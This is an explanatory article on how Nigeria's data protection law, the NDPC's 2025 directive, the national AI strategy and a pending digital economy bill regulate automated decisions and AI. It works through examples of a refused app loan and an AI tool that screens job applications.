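# The Nigeria Data Protection Commission on artificial intelligence and automated decisions

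## The right against fully automated decisions in the 2023 Act

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) is the federal regulator of personal data. It enforces the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023*, a general privacy law that covers companies, public bodies and individuals who handle information about identifiable people. Nigeria had no statute on artificial intelligence when the Act passed, and the law firm Templars still found none in *Legal Boundaries of AI Driven Recruitment in Nigeria* (2025). The general law therefore applies when a bank, an employer or a ministry leaves a decision to software. Its most direct rule on this is section 37, which protects people against certain decisions that a machine makes without human involvement.

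### The Commission and its powers

Until 2022, the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) handled data protection under a 2019 regulation. On 4 February 2022, the communications ministry announced that a separate Nigeria Data Protection Bureau would take over this work, according to the law firm AELEX's *Official launch of Nigeria's Data Protection Bureau*. TheCable's *Buhari approves creation of data protection bureau, appoints Olatunji as CEO* reports that President Muhammadu Buhari appointed Vincent Olatunji to lead it on the minister's recommendation. The Bureau still had no statute of its own, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained* lists among the reasons for the new law, along with the needs of a national digital identity programme.

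President Bola Tinubu signed the Act, which created the Commission, on 12 June 2023, the date given on the NDPC's *who we are* page. Section 64 carried the Bureau's staff, contracts and existing rules over to the new body. Olatunji stayed on as its head, with the title National Commissioner, and still held the post in November 2026. That month he told journalists that the Commission puts compliance and remediation ahead of fines, as Nnamani (2026) reported in *18 countries visit Nigeria to study data protection framework*.

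Section 7 of the Act makes the Commission independent in performing its functions, but the President appoints the National Commissioner on the minister's recommendation, for a five-year term that can be renewed once. Under section 60, the minister may also give the Commission directives on general policy, which it must follow as far as the Act allows. On that wording, the Commission decides individual cases, but the minister can influence its general direction.

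Section 6 gives the Commission power to issue regulations and directives, demand information, investigate and impose penalties. After an investigation, it can order an organisation under section 48 to remedy a violation, compensate the people harmed, account for its profits or pay a penalty. The maximum penalty depends on whether the organisation is "of major importance", which is determined by how many people's data it handles or by its importance to the economy, society or national security. For these organisations the maximum is ₦10 million or 2 per cent of the previous year's gross revenue, whichever is greater. For others it is ₦2 million or the same 2 per cent, whichever is greater. The two maximums differ only for organisations with revenue below ₦500 million, since 2 per cent of ₦500 million is ₦10 million.

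Section 49 separately makes it a crime for an organisation to disobey one of the Commission's compliance orders. A court can impose a fine up to the same ceilings, a prison term of up to a year, or both.

### What section 37 provides

In the Act, the data subject is the person the data is about. The data controller decides why and how to process the data, and a data processor processes it on the controller's behalf. If a bank decides to score its loan applicants and a software company runs the scoring model for it, the bank is the controller and the company is the processor. Section 37 puts its duties on the controller, so the bank cannot pass them to its supplier. The Act also uses "profiling" without defining it. In data protection law, the term usually means automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

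Section 37(1) protects the data subject against a decision "based solely on automated processing of personal data, including profiling", if the decision has "legal or similar significant effects" for that person. Profiling alone does not meet this test. When a retailer's software sorts customers into groups, for example, the protection applies only if the sorting leads to such an effect on one of them.

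Subsection 2 lifts the protection when the decision is necessary to make or carry out a contract between the person and the controller, when a written law authorises the decision and contains suitable measures to protect the person's rights, or when the person has consented. Under section 26, the controller must prove consent, and silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. The Commission's later directive also lists fully automated decisions among the types of processing that require consent.

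Subsection 3 requires the controller to provide safeguards that let the data subject have a person at the controller intervene, state a point of view and contest the decision. The subsection sets no deadline for any of these. It also does not require the human reviewer to have the competence or authority to reverse the result, although a reviewer who only runs the same software again would be of little use.

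How much this right protects a person in practice depends largely on the word "solely". Section 65 strictly defines automated decision-making as a decision made "without any human involvement". If a loan officer approves a hundred machine-made refusals with a single click, a literal reading of the definition would put all of them outside section 37, because a human took part. But any controller could then avoid the section with almost no effort, which fits badly with the Act's stated aim of safeguarding data subjects' rights and with the duty of care in section 24(3). The text also gives some support for a broader reading, because the defined term appears in section 37 only as its marginal heading, and subsection 1 has its own wording. The reading based on the Act's purpose seems better, but a controller's lawyer could make a serious argument for the literal one.

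The same difficulty arises when one company computes a score and another acts on it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a bureau's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The ruling does not bind Nigerian courts, but it would be an obvious precedent to cite because the Nigerian and EU laws have similar wording.

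The Act also does not define "legal or similar significant effects". Cancelling a contract or denying a statutory benefit plainly has a legal effect. In considering other effects, lawyers have started with jobs and credit. Templars apply section 37 to software that screens job applicants, and a commentary on Mondaq, a legal articles site, singles out employment and credit evaluation as areas where profiling can entrench bias. It is much harder to tell whether personalised prices, a driver's ranking on a delivery platform or a two-day freeze on an account would qualify.

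It is also unclear whether section 37 forbids these decisions from the outset or only lets people opt out of them. Mondaq's commentary describes a right to opt out. The section's structure suggests a prohibition, because a controller that could automate until somebody complained would have little reason to seek consent beforehand. European regulators read the equivalent EU provision as a prohibition too. The difference matters greatly to anyone who never learns that software made the decision, since that person would not know to opt out.

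### Notice, access, objection and impact assessment

Several other provisions of the Act help people learn about automated decisions so that they can contest them. Under section 27(1)(g), a controller must tell people, before collecting their data, that it uses automated decision-making, its significance and likely consequences for them, and that they may object to and challenge it. This information belongs in a privacy policy written in clear and accessible language. The duty also covers data that the controller obtains from someone else, unless the person already has the information or providing it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort or expense.

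Section 34(1)(a)(viii) lets the data subject ask for much the same information later through an access request. Both provisions use the defined term, which covers only decisions made "without any human involvement", so a controller that keeps a person somewhere in the process may not have to give specific notice about its software. The general duty to process data fairly and transparently would still apply.

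The right to object in section 36 is broader because it covers any processing of a person's data, automated or not. When a person objects, the controller must stop the processing unless it can demonstrate a public interest or other legitimate grounds that override the person's rights and interests. If the objection is to direct marketing, including related profiling, the controller must stop without exception.

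Section 28 requires a controller to carry out a data privacy impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing and its purpose, evaluates whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and sets out measures against them. If the assessment shows that the risk would remain high despite those measures, the controller must consult the Commission before the processing starts. The section does not mention AI or automated decisions, and it leaves the Commission to specify which kinds of processing require an assessment.

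### How the wording compares with the GDPR

Section 37 follows Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, almost phrase by phrase. The basic right, the three exceptions and the three named safeguards are the same, but the two provisions differ in a few notable ways.

The GDPR's consent exception requires "explicit" consent, while the Act's requires only consent. The omission does not appear to be a general drafting habit, since section 30 requires explicit consent before a charity or similar body discloses sensitive data to outsiders. The Future of Privacy Forum also draws this contrast. Section 65 narrows the practical gap by requiring consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. But an affirmative action is enough, so a tap on a well-labelled button could satisfy the Nigerian test where European law would look for an express statement.

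The Act's notice rules differ more from the GDPR's. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require a controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, together with its significance and consequences. The Act requires notice of the significance and consequences but not the logic. A Nigerian lender could therefore tell applicants that software makes the decision and may refuse them, without saying which kinds of data count against them. An applicant can argue from the transparency principle in section 24, and the 2025 directive partly fills the gap, but the Act contains no express right to an explanation. Richard (2025), in *Safeguarding Data Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence in Nigeria*, counts opacity in automated decisions among the problems that persist despite the Act.

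The Nigerian Act's safeguards are broader than the GDPR's. The GDPR gives people the rights to human intervention, to comment and to contest when a decision rests on contract or consent. Where a law authorises the decision, the GDPR leaves the choice of suitable measures to that law. Section 37(3) of the Act doesn't make this distinction, so its safeguards should apply under all three exceptions: contract, consent and authorisation by law. The law firm OAL shares this reading and lists statutory provisions among the cases where people keep these rights. If another Nigerian statute authorised automated decisions on terms inconsistent with section 37(3), section 63 would give the Act priority.

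The GDPR also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health or religion, in solely automated decisions. Section 37 has no equivalent, so the Act's general rules on sensitive data in section 30 apply instead.

### Police, security and other exempt bodies

Section 3(2) of the Act exempts some processing from most of the duties in Part V, which include notice and impact assessment. The exemption covers public authorities that investigate or prosecute crime, respond to a public health emergency or protect national security. It also covers legal claims, and it covers journalism and artistic or educational publication where the duties would be incompatible with them. Anyone relying on the exemption must still respect the principles of data processing, have a lawful basis, follow the rule on data protection officers and report breaches.

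A police force using a risk-scoring system therefore has no duty to announce it under section 27 or to assess it beforehand under section 28. Section 37 still applies, however, because it is in Part VI, which the exemption does not cover. Article 5(2) of the NDPC's *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025* confirms this by listing all of Part VI among the provisions that bind exempt bodies "at the minimum".

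Police work seldom rests on a contract with the suspect or on the suspect's consent, so a force that wanted software alone to make a significant decision about someone would normally need a written law that authorises it and contains safeguards. But without notice, a person may not know there is a decision to contest, and would have to think of making an access request under section 34. Section 3(3) also allows the Commission to widen the exemption by regulation to cover further types of data and processing.

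### A refused loan

In February 2023, before the Act, Olatunji said that the Bureau was investigating more than 110 companies over possible data breaches, according to the IAPP's *Nigeria Data Protection Bureau commissioner investigates potential data breaches* (2023). Some were online lenders, and he pointed to their intrusive mobile apps. Online lending also shows how section 37 would work.

Suppose a woman in Ibadan applies for a loan through an app, which checks her credit bureau record and refuses her within seconds, without any employee seeing the application. Section 37 applies if the refusal is significant enough, which is likely if she needs the loan for rent or stock but more debatable if it is a very small advance. The same test applies to a lender abroad, because section 2 of the Act covers foreign controllers that process the data of people in Nigeria.

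The lender would probably invoke the contract exception first and argue that it cannot offer instant small loans without automation. It would have trouble meeting the requirement that automation be "necessary", because automation makes such lending cheaper and faster, but it is harder to show that no human could review a refusal before it took effect. If the lender relied on consent instead, it would have to prove that the applicant gave it freely. Under section 26, it matters whether the lender made the service conditional on her agreeing to processing that the loan did not require. To rely on the remaining exception, the lender would have to point to a written law that authorises automated credit decisions and protects applicants.

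Before taking her details, the lender had to tell her who it was, why and on what lawful basis it wanted the data, who would receive them and how long it would keep them. It also had to tell her about her rights, including the right to complain to the Commission, and explain that software would make the decision and what that could mean for her. The same duty applies to the credit bureau record, subject to the exceptions for data from other sources.

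After the refusal, she can ask for a copy of her data and any available information on where the lender got it. This may be her most useful right. If the bureau has recorded another person's default under her name, she can have the error corrected under section 34 and then use the correction to contest the refusal. Under section 37(3), she can insist that a person review the case and hear her side. She has no express right to learn how the model weighed her data, and the reviewer may refuse her again.

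If the lender ignores her, she can use the directive's standard grievance form, which has a box for unlawful automated processing and calls for a decision within 30 days or any shorter period she sets. She can also complain directly to the Commission without using the form, or sue for damages under section 51 if a violation has caused her loss. If the Commission finds a violation, the higher penalty ceiling would probably apply, because the directive places financial technology firms in its top class of organisations of major importance.

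## The 2025 directive's rules for artificial intelligence

Section 37 of the Act gives people safeguards against automated decisions, but it contains no instructions for building or testing the software that makes them. The NDPC gave some instructions in its 2025 directive, which has 52 articles and ten schedules. Article 43 deals explicitly with AI, and several other articles apply to it indirectly.

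The directive has more force than a guidance note. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Nigeria* classes it as subsidiary legislation, meaning rules a public body makes under powers given by an Act. Anigbogu's *From principles to practice* goes further and treats any failure to follow the directive as a breach of the Act. However, the directive states some duties with "shall" and others only as what an organisation "is expected to" do, and a controller could argue that the softer phrase is advice.

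### From the draft to the final text

The Commission published a draft, the *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2024*, in 2024. Olatunji signed the final version on 20 March 2025, and it came into force on 19 September 2025, according to Anigbogu and Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 General Application and Implementation Directive 2025*. The directive has no commencement clause, and some of its deadlines run from the date of issue. For example, organisations using software to process sensitive data had four months to submit an impact assessment. That period ended in July 2025, two months before the directive took effect, so the Commission would have trouble penalising anyone for missing the deadline.

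The article on emerging technologies barely changed between the draft and the final text. It moved from Article 44 to Article 43 and kept the same steps in the same order. The draft's instruction to "calibrate the capabilities" of tools to what the law permits became an instruction to "design" them that way. The final article also refers to Schedule 6 for the list of vulnerabilities organisations must consider.

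Other changes to the draft matter more for AI. The Commission added data subjects' rights, including those in section 37, to the list of provisions that bind police and other exempt bodies, and added a question about profiling to the audit form. But it narrowed the rule on consent to automated decisions by removing "socio-economic" from the draft's phrase "legal or socio-economic effects". On a literal reading, the rule may now cover only decisions with legal effects, which could exclude the rejection of a job application.

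### Article 43 step by step

Article 43 applies to controllers and processors that use, or plan to use, emerging technologies to process personal data. Its examples are AI, the Internet of Things (everyday devices that collect and send data) and blockchain (a shared digital record that is very hard to alter). The article would not cover a model that forecasts rainfall from satellite images, because the model uses no personal data.

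The organisation starts by setting technical and organisational parameters for the tool, so that its design stays within the law. It has to take six matters into account:

- the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision
- the right to have personal data erased
- safeguards for sensitive data
- safeguards for children and other vulnerable groups
- the rules on sending data abroad
- privacy by design and by default, which means building protection in from the outset and making it the standard setting.

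Erasure is probably the hardest of these for AI, because a company cannot easily remove what a trained model has learned from a customer's record, even after deleting that record from its database. Article 43 therefore mentions two techniques that work best when applied before training: synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones, and tokenisation, which replaces identifying details with substitute codes.

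The organisation must document its parameters and file them with its annual audit return. It must also carry out an impact assessment that covers disparate outcomes and the vulnerability of the people affected. Schedule 6 lists factors in vulnerability, including age, health, financial difficulty, physical disability, and a lack of free will, education, digital literacy or online security support. The list is open-ended, but it omits gender, ethnicity and religion, which are among the first things to check for bias. Article 41 prohibits discrimination on those grounds, so an organisation that followed only Schedule 6 would miss part of its duty.

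The organisation must then determine whether it can anonymise data on collection and whether it can test the tool for a reasonable period in a low-risk setting. Under Article 43(5), this implies an obligation to take reasonable measures as well as to consider the question. If the tests reveal disparate outcomes, the organisation must find out whether it can address them, then change the tool and test it again until the results are satisfactory. If it cannot reduce the risk to privacy, it may discard the tool. Once a tool is in use, the controller must monitor it continuously wherever it operates.

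This sequence is sensible and much more specific than anything in the Act. Its main weakness is that organisations judge their own results. Article 43 sets no minimum test period or acceptable error rate, does not define "satisfactory", and does not require an outsider to check the results before launch. If two employers found the same gap between men's and women's scores, one could launch its tool while the other went back to fix it, and both could believe they had complied.

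### Systems that cannot comply with human rights law

Article 44 mostly concerns the Commission's own approach to new technology. The Commission must prioritize tools that strengthen privacy and consider the "utilitarian value" of emerging technologies for sustainable development.

Article 44 also says that organisations may measure their practice against a global consensus such as the United Nations resolution on AI. They must "refrain from or cease" using any system that cannot be run without breaching international human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" for people's rights. The wording of this requirement comes almost verbatim from a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted in March 2024. That resolution is not binding and only calls on states and others to act, but Article 44 uses "shall".

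This is the closest the directive comes to banning any kind of AI, but it names no forbidden uses, and few technologies are impossible to operate lawfully. Face recognition, for instance, can unlock a phone or identify people at a protest. The phrase "undue risks" could cover much more, but the Commission would have to decide what it means case by case. The duty seems to apply to all controllers and processors, since it is addressed to them generally. A company might still argue that it applies only to organisations that choose to follow the UN resolution, because the same paragraph begins with a statement that they "may" do so.

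### Impact assessments for profiling and automated decisions

Article 28 of the directive lists 15 circumstances in which an organisation must carry out an impact assessment and file it with the Commission. The list includes profiling, automated decisions with legal or similar significant effects, and innovative technology that may pose a significant risk to privacy. It also covers whole sectors, such as health care and e-commerce.

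The entry for profiling is not limited to decisions made "solely" by automated means. Read literally, section 37 may not cover a lender whose staff approve every automated refusal, but the lender must still file an assessment because it scores people.

An accredited data protection officer, who may be an employee, must sign the assessment, and the organisation must submit it before processing begins. Article 28 sets no deadline for the Commission to respond and does not generally require its approval before processing starts. If an organisation fails to carry out an assessment, the Commission can restrict the platforms the organisation uses to deal with the public. An online lender could lose the use of its app, which might harm its business more than a fine would.

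Schedule 4 provides the assessment form. The organisation describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, considers the views of those affected and scores each part from 1 to 10. It then decides whether to go ahead, modify the processing or stop, and states how often it will review the assessment.

The form suits a database better than a predictive model. Its scale for the likelihood of harm depends largely on how easily someone could access personal data or passwords, so a biased model with excellent security might receive a low risk rating. A separate part covers disparate outcomes, but its examples are stigma from a health survey and the effects of security cameras, and it has no question about error rates. The form also labels sandboxes (controlled test environments) "optional", which is hard to reconcile with the testing duty in Article 43.

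### Prejudice, disclosure and borrowed standards

In *Ambition Without Architecture* (allAfrica, 2026), Godwin Agaba Ochube argues that algorithmic profiling, automated bias and discriminatory outcomes largely fall outside the Act's enforcement. As a description of the rules, this seems inconsistent with the directive, because Article 41 prohibits discrimination in data processing and calls for safeguards against profiles and algorithms "that could lead to prejudiced outcomes". The criticism is stronger as a claim about practice, since the prohibition achieves little unless somebody examines what the algorithms do.

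Article 42 sets ethical standards that an audit may apply. An organisation should disclose the expected outcomes of its processing, the capabilities of its technology (especially any profiling algorithms), the risks, and how it reduces them. These disclosures may partly explain an automated decision, which the Act does not expressly require. A loan applicant could learn that an algorithm profiles her and what it can do, but not necessarily why it rejected her application.

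The same article suggests sandboxes and simulations, particularly where harm is likely. If the results are worse than the organisation expected, the Commission may investigate and hold it liable for breaching its duty of care.

Article 35 covers "interoperable data privacy measures", which are best-practice templates not tied to one country's procedures. Their possible uses include automated decision-making and the deployment of AI. Where the Act calls for a specific directive from the Commission, an organisation may propose a template instead. The application must name the template's author and jurisdiction, describe its benefits and any disadvantage, and give three examples of its use. The Commission may approve it within 30 days.

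ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, is a plausible source for some of the procedures that Article 43 lacks. *Ethics, Regulation, and Responsible AI in Nigeria* (Mahmud, 2026), a presentation on the Commission's behalf, lists a certification in the standard. But organisations might choose different standards, which would make their results harder to compare.

### Whether consent is always necessary

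Article 18(1)(f) requires consent before a controller makes a solely automated decision, while section 37 also allows such decisions under a contract or a written law. Applied literally, Article 18 would make those two exceptions useless. For example, even if a statute authorised a tax office to assess simple returns automatically, the office would still need every taxpayer's consent.

Article 3(2) resolves the conflict by giving the Act priority over the directive, and Article 18 itself begins "without prejudice to" the Act. A controller that needs automation to perform a contract should therefore be able to proceed without consent. The Commission could respond that the rules do not conflict, because a controller can satisfy both by asking for consent as an extra safeguard. But requiring consent would remove two of the Act's three exceptions, which a regulator should not be able to do through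 its own rules.

Relying on a contract still carries some risk because Article 17 requires audits to strictly scrutinise any basis other than consent, unless grounds such as security or public welfare support it. Many organisations will probably ask for consent anyway. They must then ensure that refusing does not harm the person's rights and interests, which is difficult if there is no alternative to the automated process.

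### Missing and overly broad definitions

Article 52 defines neither AI nor emerging technologies. A large language model counts as AI, but a spreadsheet that adds up points for degrees and years of experience may not, even if it rejects the same applicants. The lack of definitions matters most for the duties under Article 43 to file design parameters, retest and monitor, because these apply only to emerging technologies. It matters less for impact assessments, since Article 28 covers profiling with any technology.

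Article 52 defines a disparate outcome too broadly, as "an adverse effect of carrying out an appropriate task", and adds that the task becomes unlawful if it could result in one. Read literally, this would outlaw ordinary hiring, exams and lending, since all of them adversely affect the people who are turned down or fail. The definition also requires no comparison between groups, unlike the similar term "disparate impact" in US discrimination law, which refers to a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others.

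Article 42 uses yet another test, which is whether the outcome is adversely different from what the organisation originally expected. An employer that expected its tool to be biased could therefore claim that there was no disparate outcome, although it would still violate Article 41.

The steps in Article 43 support a narrower meaning. Organisations must look for disparate outcomes and try to fix them, which would make little sense if the mere possibility of one made a tool unlawful. It seems more reasonable to limit the term to adverse effects that are unjustified or fall unfairly on particular people. Organisations cannot be sure of this until the Commission or a court settles the point.

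### Smaller organisations and the audit return

Whether an organisation must file an annual audit return depends on its size and sector, not on its use of AI. Schedule 7 divides organisations of major importance into three levels.

| Level | Examples | People whose data it processes in six months | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-high | Commercial banks, insurers, fintechs | More than 5,000 | Yes |
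| Extra-high | Ministries, universities, microfinance banks | 1,000 to 5,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary-high | Schools, primary health centres, small hotels | 200 to 1,000 | No, if it renews its registration annually |

The directive is better read as exempting ordinary-high organisations from filing returns if they renew their registration each year. Article 9(3) expressly exempts them, Article 7 names only the two higher levels, and Schedule 10 sets filing fees only for those two levels. However, Article 10(6) appears to require returns from all three levels, and Templars' *Data Protection Compliance in Nigeria* (2026) describes the duty in similarly general terms.

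A school with 600 pupils that buys AI software to predict exam failures therefore has to assess and test it, but is exempt from filing the return that would include the design parameters. It must still send the Commission an impact assessment, because Article 28 has no size threshold. A small AI lender must also file returns, because Schedule 7 places all fintechs in the top level.

On the return form in Schedule 2, an organisation states its legal basis for profiling and marketing, whether it has ever carried out an impact assessment, and whether it deployed new technology in the past year. A question added after the draft covers whether it considered the Act when specifying, designing and testing that technology. No question mentions AI by name, so a bank could answer them all without disclosing that an algorithm approves its loans, although the impact assessment filed with the return should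 reveal it. The form also has no line for the design parameters, or for the statement on consent to automated decisions that Article 18(2) requires.

According to Mondaq, the Commission has indicated that it will use the returns to assess how major organisations use AI. To do that well, it would need to request more information or change the form, and Article 10 allows both. It would also need more returns, since filings and registrations in 2026 were below 5 per cent of the expected level, according to EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level*. The penalty for filing late is half the filing fee, or at most ₦500,000 even for the largest organisations.

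### A tool that screens job applications

Stren & Blan Partners' *Beyond future AI laws* lists automated recruitment tools among the systems that may already be subject to binding duties. Suppose a long-established retail chain in Lagos receives 6,000 applications every six months. It plans to start using a supplier's AI tool on 1 June that scores each CV, passes the best 300 to a recruiter and rejects the rest by email. The chain handles enough applications to fall in the top level, so it must file returns.

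Nobody at the chain would look at the 5,700 rejected applications, so section 37 probably applies. Consent is the safest basis, because the chain would struggle to show that rejecting people automatically is necessary for a contract. Applicants who refuse consent would need another route, such as having a recruiter read their CVs. If recruiters properly reviewed every rejection, the chain could argue that it made no solely automated decisions. It would still have to assess, test and monitor the tool, because it would be profiling applicants with AI.

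To test the tool, the chain could run it on past applications, without acting on the scores, and compare the tool's choices with those of its recruiters. It might find that the tool marks down women who took several years out to raise children. It would then have to change the scoring and test again, and abandon the tool if it could not correct the problem.

Data for this test may be hard to find. Article 21 requires organisations to destroy an unsuccessful applicant's data within six months unless they have a justifiable reason to keep them for a future legal claim. Organisations could keep anonymised records for longer, but the records would need enough detail to compare groups without identifying anyone.

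| When | What the chain must do |
|---|---|
| Before the supplier receives any applicants' data | Sign a data processing agreement that covers the purpose, location, security and risks of the processing |
| Before 1 June | Set and document the design parameters, and complete the Schedule 4 assessment, including the effects on older and disabled applicants and people with little digital literacy |
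| Before 1 June | Test for disparate outcomes, including by gender, ethnicity and religion, and record the results and any changes |
| Before 1 June | Have an accredited data protection officer sign the impact assessment, and submit it to the Commission |
| When people apply | Explain the tool, its capabilities and risks, and how to complain, and obtain consent if relying on it |
| From 1 June | Monitor the results continuously, and let rejected applicants ask for human intervention and contest the decision |
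| By 31 March the next year | File the audit return through a licensed compliance firm, with the design parameters and the outcome of the impact assessment |

The Commission would receive the impact assessment before the launch, but it might not see the design parameters until ten months after it. By then, about 10,000 people would have applied through the tool. A shop that handled fewer than 200 people's data would normally file no return, but it would have the same duties to assess and test the tool before using it.

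## The draft national AI strategy and proposed legislation, 2024 to 2026

While the Commission worked on its directive, the communications ministry was preparing a national AI strategy and members of the National Assembly were introducing bills to regulate AI directly. Section 5 of the Act requires the Commission to advise the government on data protection policy and to send the Minister any legislative proposals needed to strengthen data protection. The Commission cannot introduce a bill, and section 5 does not oblige the government to seek, follow or publish its advice. The Minister is Bosun Tijani, whose communications and digital economy ministry produced the AI strategy and carries out much of its technology policy through NITDA.

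### The August 2024 draft

Tijani released the draft strategy on 3 August 2024 and asked for public comments, according to Babalola's *The Draft National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*. Much of it came from a four-day workshop that April, where more than 120 people divided into eight working groups. The ministry, FMCIDE, thanks five organisations by name in its *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024): Lagos Business School, the training organisation Data Science Nigeria, NITDA, the telecoms regulator and the state-owned network company Galaxy Backbone. The NDPC is not among them, although the ministry also thanks unnamed "other stakeholders".

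The draft lists the Act among the existing laws the strategy is based on. It takes four points from the Act: collecting only the data needed for a stated purpose, letting people correct or erase their data, keeping sensitive data secure, and being transparent. It leaves out the right in section 37 not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Elsewhere, the draft notes that the Act "does not particularly address AI-related data concepts".

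The draft also treats privacy partly as a constraint on AI, warning that rigid rules on consumer data could lead to badly trained algorithms. It recommends surveying citizens' attitudes before Nigeria defines its approach to privacy, which is odd advice because Nigeria had passed a general privacy law a year earlier. However, the draft's table of risks to the strategy gives its only "extreme" rating to public distrust over bias and privacy violations. Babalola, who works in data protection, argued that the draft diminishes privacy, and the omission of section 37 partly supports this criticism.

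The draft strategy mentions the Commission only as an example of a government body on a map of Nigeria's AI organisations. The ministry proposed a new, independent AI regulator to enforce national AI principles, mediate disputes and review how organisations use AI. Projects would also go through an ethics assessment before deployment. The draft does not explain how this assessment would fit with the impact assessments that the Act already requires, or what would happen if the new regulator and the Commission disagreed about a system. The implementation chapter, which might have covered these questions, has four headings but no text.

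### The final strategy and the Commission's input

The government launched the strategy in Lagos in April 2025, as Ozibo (2025) reported in *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*. The ministry released the final document on 19 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The Commission's directive came into force the same day.

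The strategy is non-binding (Buza and Taha, 2026, *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*), so it did not change anyone's duties under the Act or the directive. It covers 2025 to 2029 and keeps the draft's three objectives of economic growth, social inclusion and technological leadership. In March 2026, *Tijani* (Emenike, 2026) reported that the National Assembly's final approval was still expected within weeks. Approval would give the strategy political weight, but legislation would be needed to turn its proposals into legal duties.

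The *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), published by NITDA's centre for AI and robotics (NCAIR), has 151 entries in its list of contributors. One is Chiderah Ike-Okonkwo of the "Nigeria Data Protection Bureau", the name of the Commission's predecessor. NITDA has three entries and Meta has five. The list does not record what Ike-Okonkwo proposed or whether the proposals represented the Commission's position. The Commission does not appear to have published a submission on the draft, so its influence on the final strategy is unknown.

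In *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways in Nigeria's National AI Strategy*, the lawyer Chukwuyere Izuogu (2026), another contributor to the strategy, calls it timely and strategically important. However, its institutions have been slow to appear. According to Buza and Taha, the government was still aiming to set up the ethics expert group in mid-2026, and proposals for a dedicated AI regulator were still before the National Assembly.

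### What the digital economy bill would require

Chapter Five of the National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025) contains the most detailed proposal for regulating AI. The rest of the bill deals mainly with electronic contracts, digital signatures and online public services. Buza and Taha list the bill's latest stage as first reading, a formal introduction without debate, in both chambers in July 2024. Nothing public indicates that it has become law since.

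The bill's broad definition of AI includes machine learning, generative AI, and systems based on logic or statistics, so it could cover a fairly simple program for scoring loan applicants. The definition does not require a system to use personal data, so the bill would apply to some systems that the Commission's rules do not cover.

Section 63 of the bill sets principles for anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI. Systems must be fair, explainable, safe and subject to meaningful human oversight. A specific person or body must be accountable for each system, and people must be able to contest its decisions and obtain a remedy. The section also requires compliance with the Data Protection Act.

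Section 64 adds duties for developers, suppliers and operators, whom the bill confusingly calls "artificial intelligence agents". They must:

- assess and manage risks
- tell users and affected people what the system does and where its limits lie
- detect and reduce discrimination, including indirect bias
- keep records that allow an independent audit
- allow human intervention where the system could seriously affect people's rights
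- cooperate with both NITDA and the NDPC.

These duties vary with the system's risk, its stage of development and the organisation's technical and economic capacity. That would spare a two-person start-up the paperwork expected of a bank. But it would give a small lender an argument for weaker safeguards, even though its customers may be just as badly affected as a bank's.

Under section 65 of the bill, NITDA "may" sort AI systems into risk categories by regulation, with the Minister's approval. It would have to consider eight factors, including the system's purpose, the severity and reversibility of possible harm, and whether vulnerable groups are affected. Adaramola observes in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* that the framework is risk-based even though the bill itself classifies no risks. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool could not tell from the bill alone how strictly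 NITDA would treat the tool.

Under the bill, NITDA could inspect and audit systems, accredit independent auditors, demand documents and suspend activities that pose an imminent or serious risk. It could also order a violator to fix the problem, compensate people or give up profits. The maximum penalty would be ₦10 million or 2 per cent of the previous year's revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. This matches the Act's higher ceiling, but the bill has no lower ceiling for smaller organisations, so a start-up with little revenue could face a maximum penalty five times as high as under the Act.

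### The sandbox

Sections 70 to 77 would require NITDA to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies could test AI under supervision and with some rules temporarily relaxed. NITDA would give priority to Nigerian start-ups and projects for underserved communities, among others. Participants would have to report regularly on results, complaints and new risks, and NITDA could remove those that broke the rules or endangered people's rights. It could also accept a successful test as evidence of compliance.

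Participants would still have to meet "fundamental obligations" on data protection, which the bill does not list. NITDA might regard securing patient records as fundamental but filing an impact assessment as a formality. The Commission could reasonably reply that its directive requires the filing and that NITDA has no power to waive it.

It is also unclear whether the Commission would help design the sandbox. NITDA must work with "relevant sectoral regulators", a phrase that fits the central bank better than a privacy regulator that covers every sector. In November 2025 the Commission published a guide, based on impact assessments of nine early-stage AI innovators, that recommends a sandbox for AI data governance, according to Buza and Taha. A joint sandbox would save companies from testing the same product twice, but the bill leaves the arrangements between agencies to NITDA's regulations.

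### Two regulators for the same system

Adaramola expects NITDA to lead on AI, with the Commission actively involved. The Commission does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill's AI chapter or testified about it. If the bill passed in its present form, the two bodies would have much in common:

| | The Commission, under the Act and directive | NITDA, under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | In force | Proposed |
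| Systems covered | Any that process personal data | Any AI system used or relied upon in Nigeria |
| Risk assessment | Required for high-risk processing, including profiling | Required in proportion to the system's risk |
| Bias | Prohibited, with a duty to test AI tools | Prohibited, with a duty to detect and reduce it |
| Compensation orders | Yes | Yes |
| Highest penalty | ₦10 million or 2 per cent of revenue | ₦10 million or 2 per cent of revenue from Nigeria |

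If a lender's software wrongly rejected traders from one ethnic group, the Commission could investigate discriminatory profiling and NITDA could investigate an unfair AI system. Chapter Five does not determine which body should go first or prevent both from penalising the same conduct. A lender with ₦5 billion in revenue, all from Nigeria, could face a penalty of up to ₦100 million from each.

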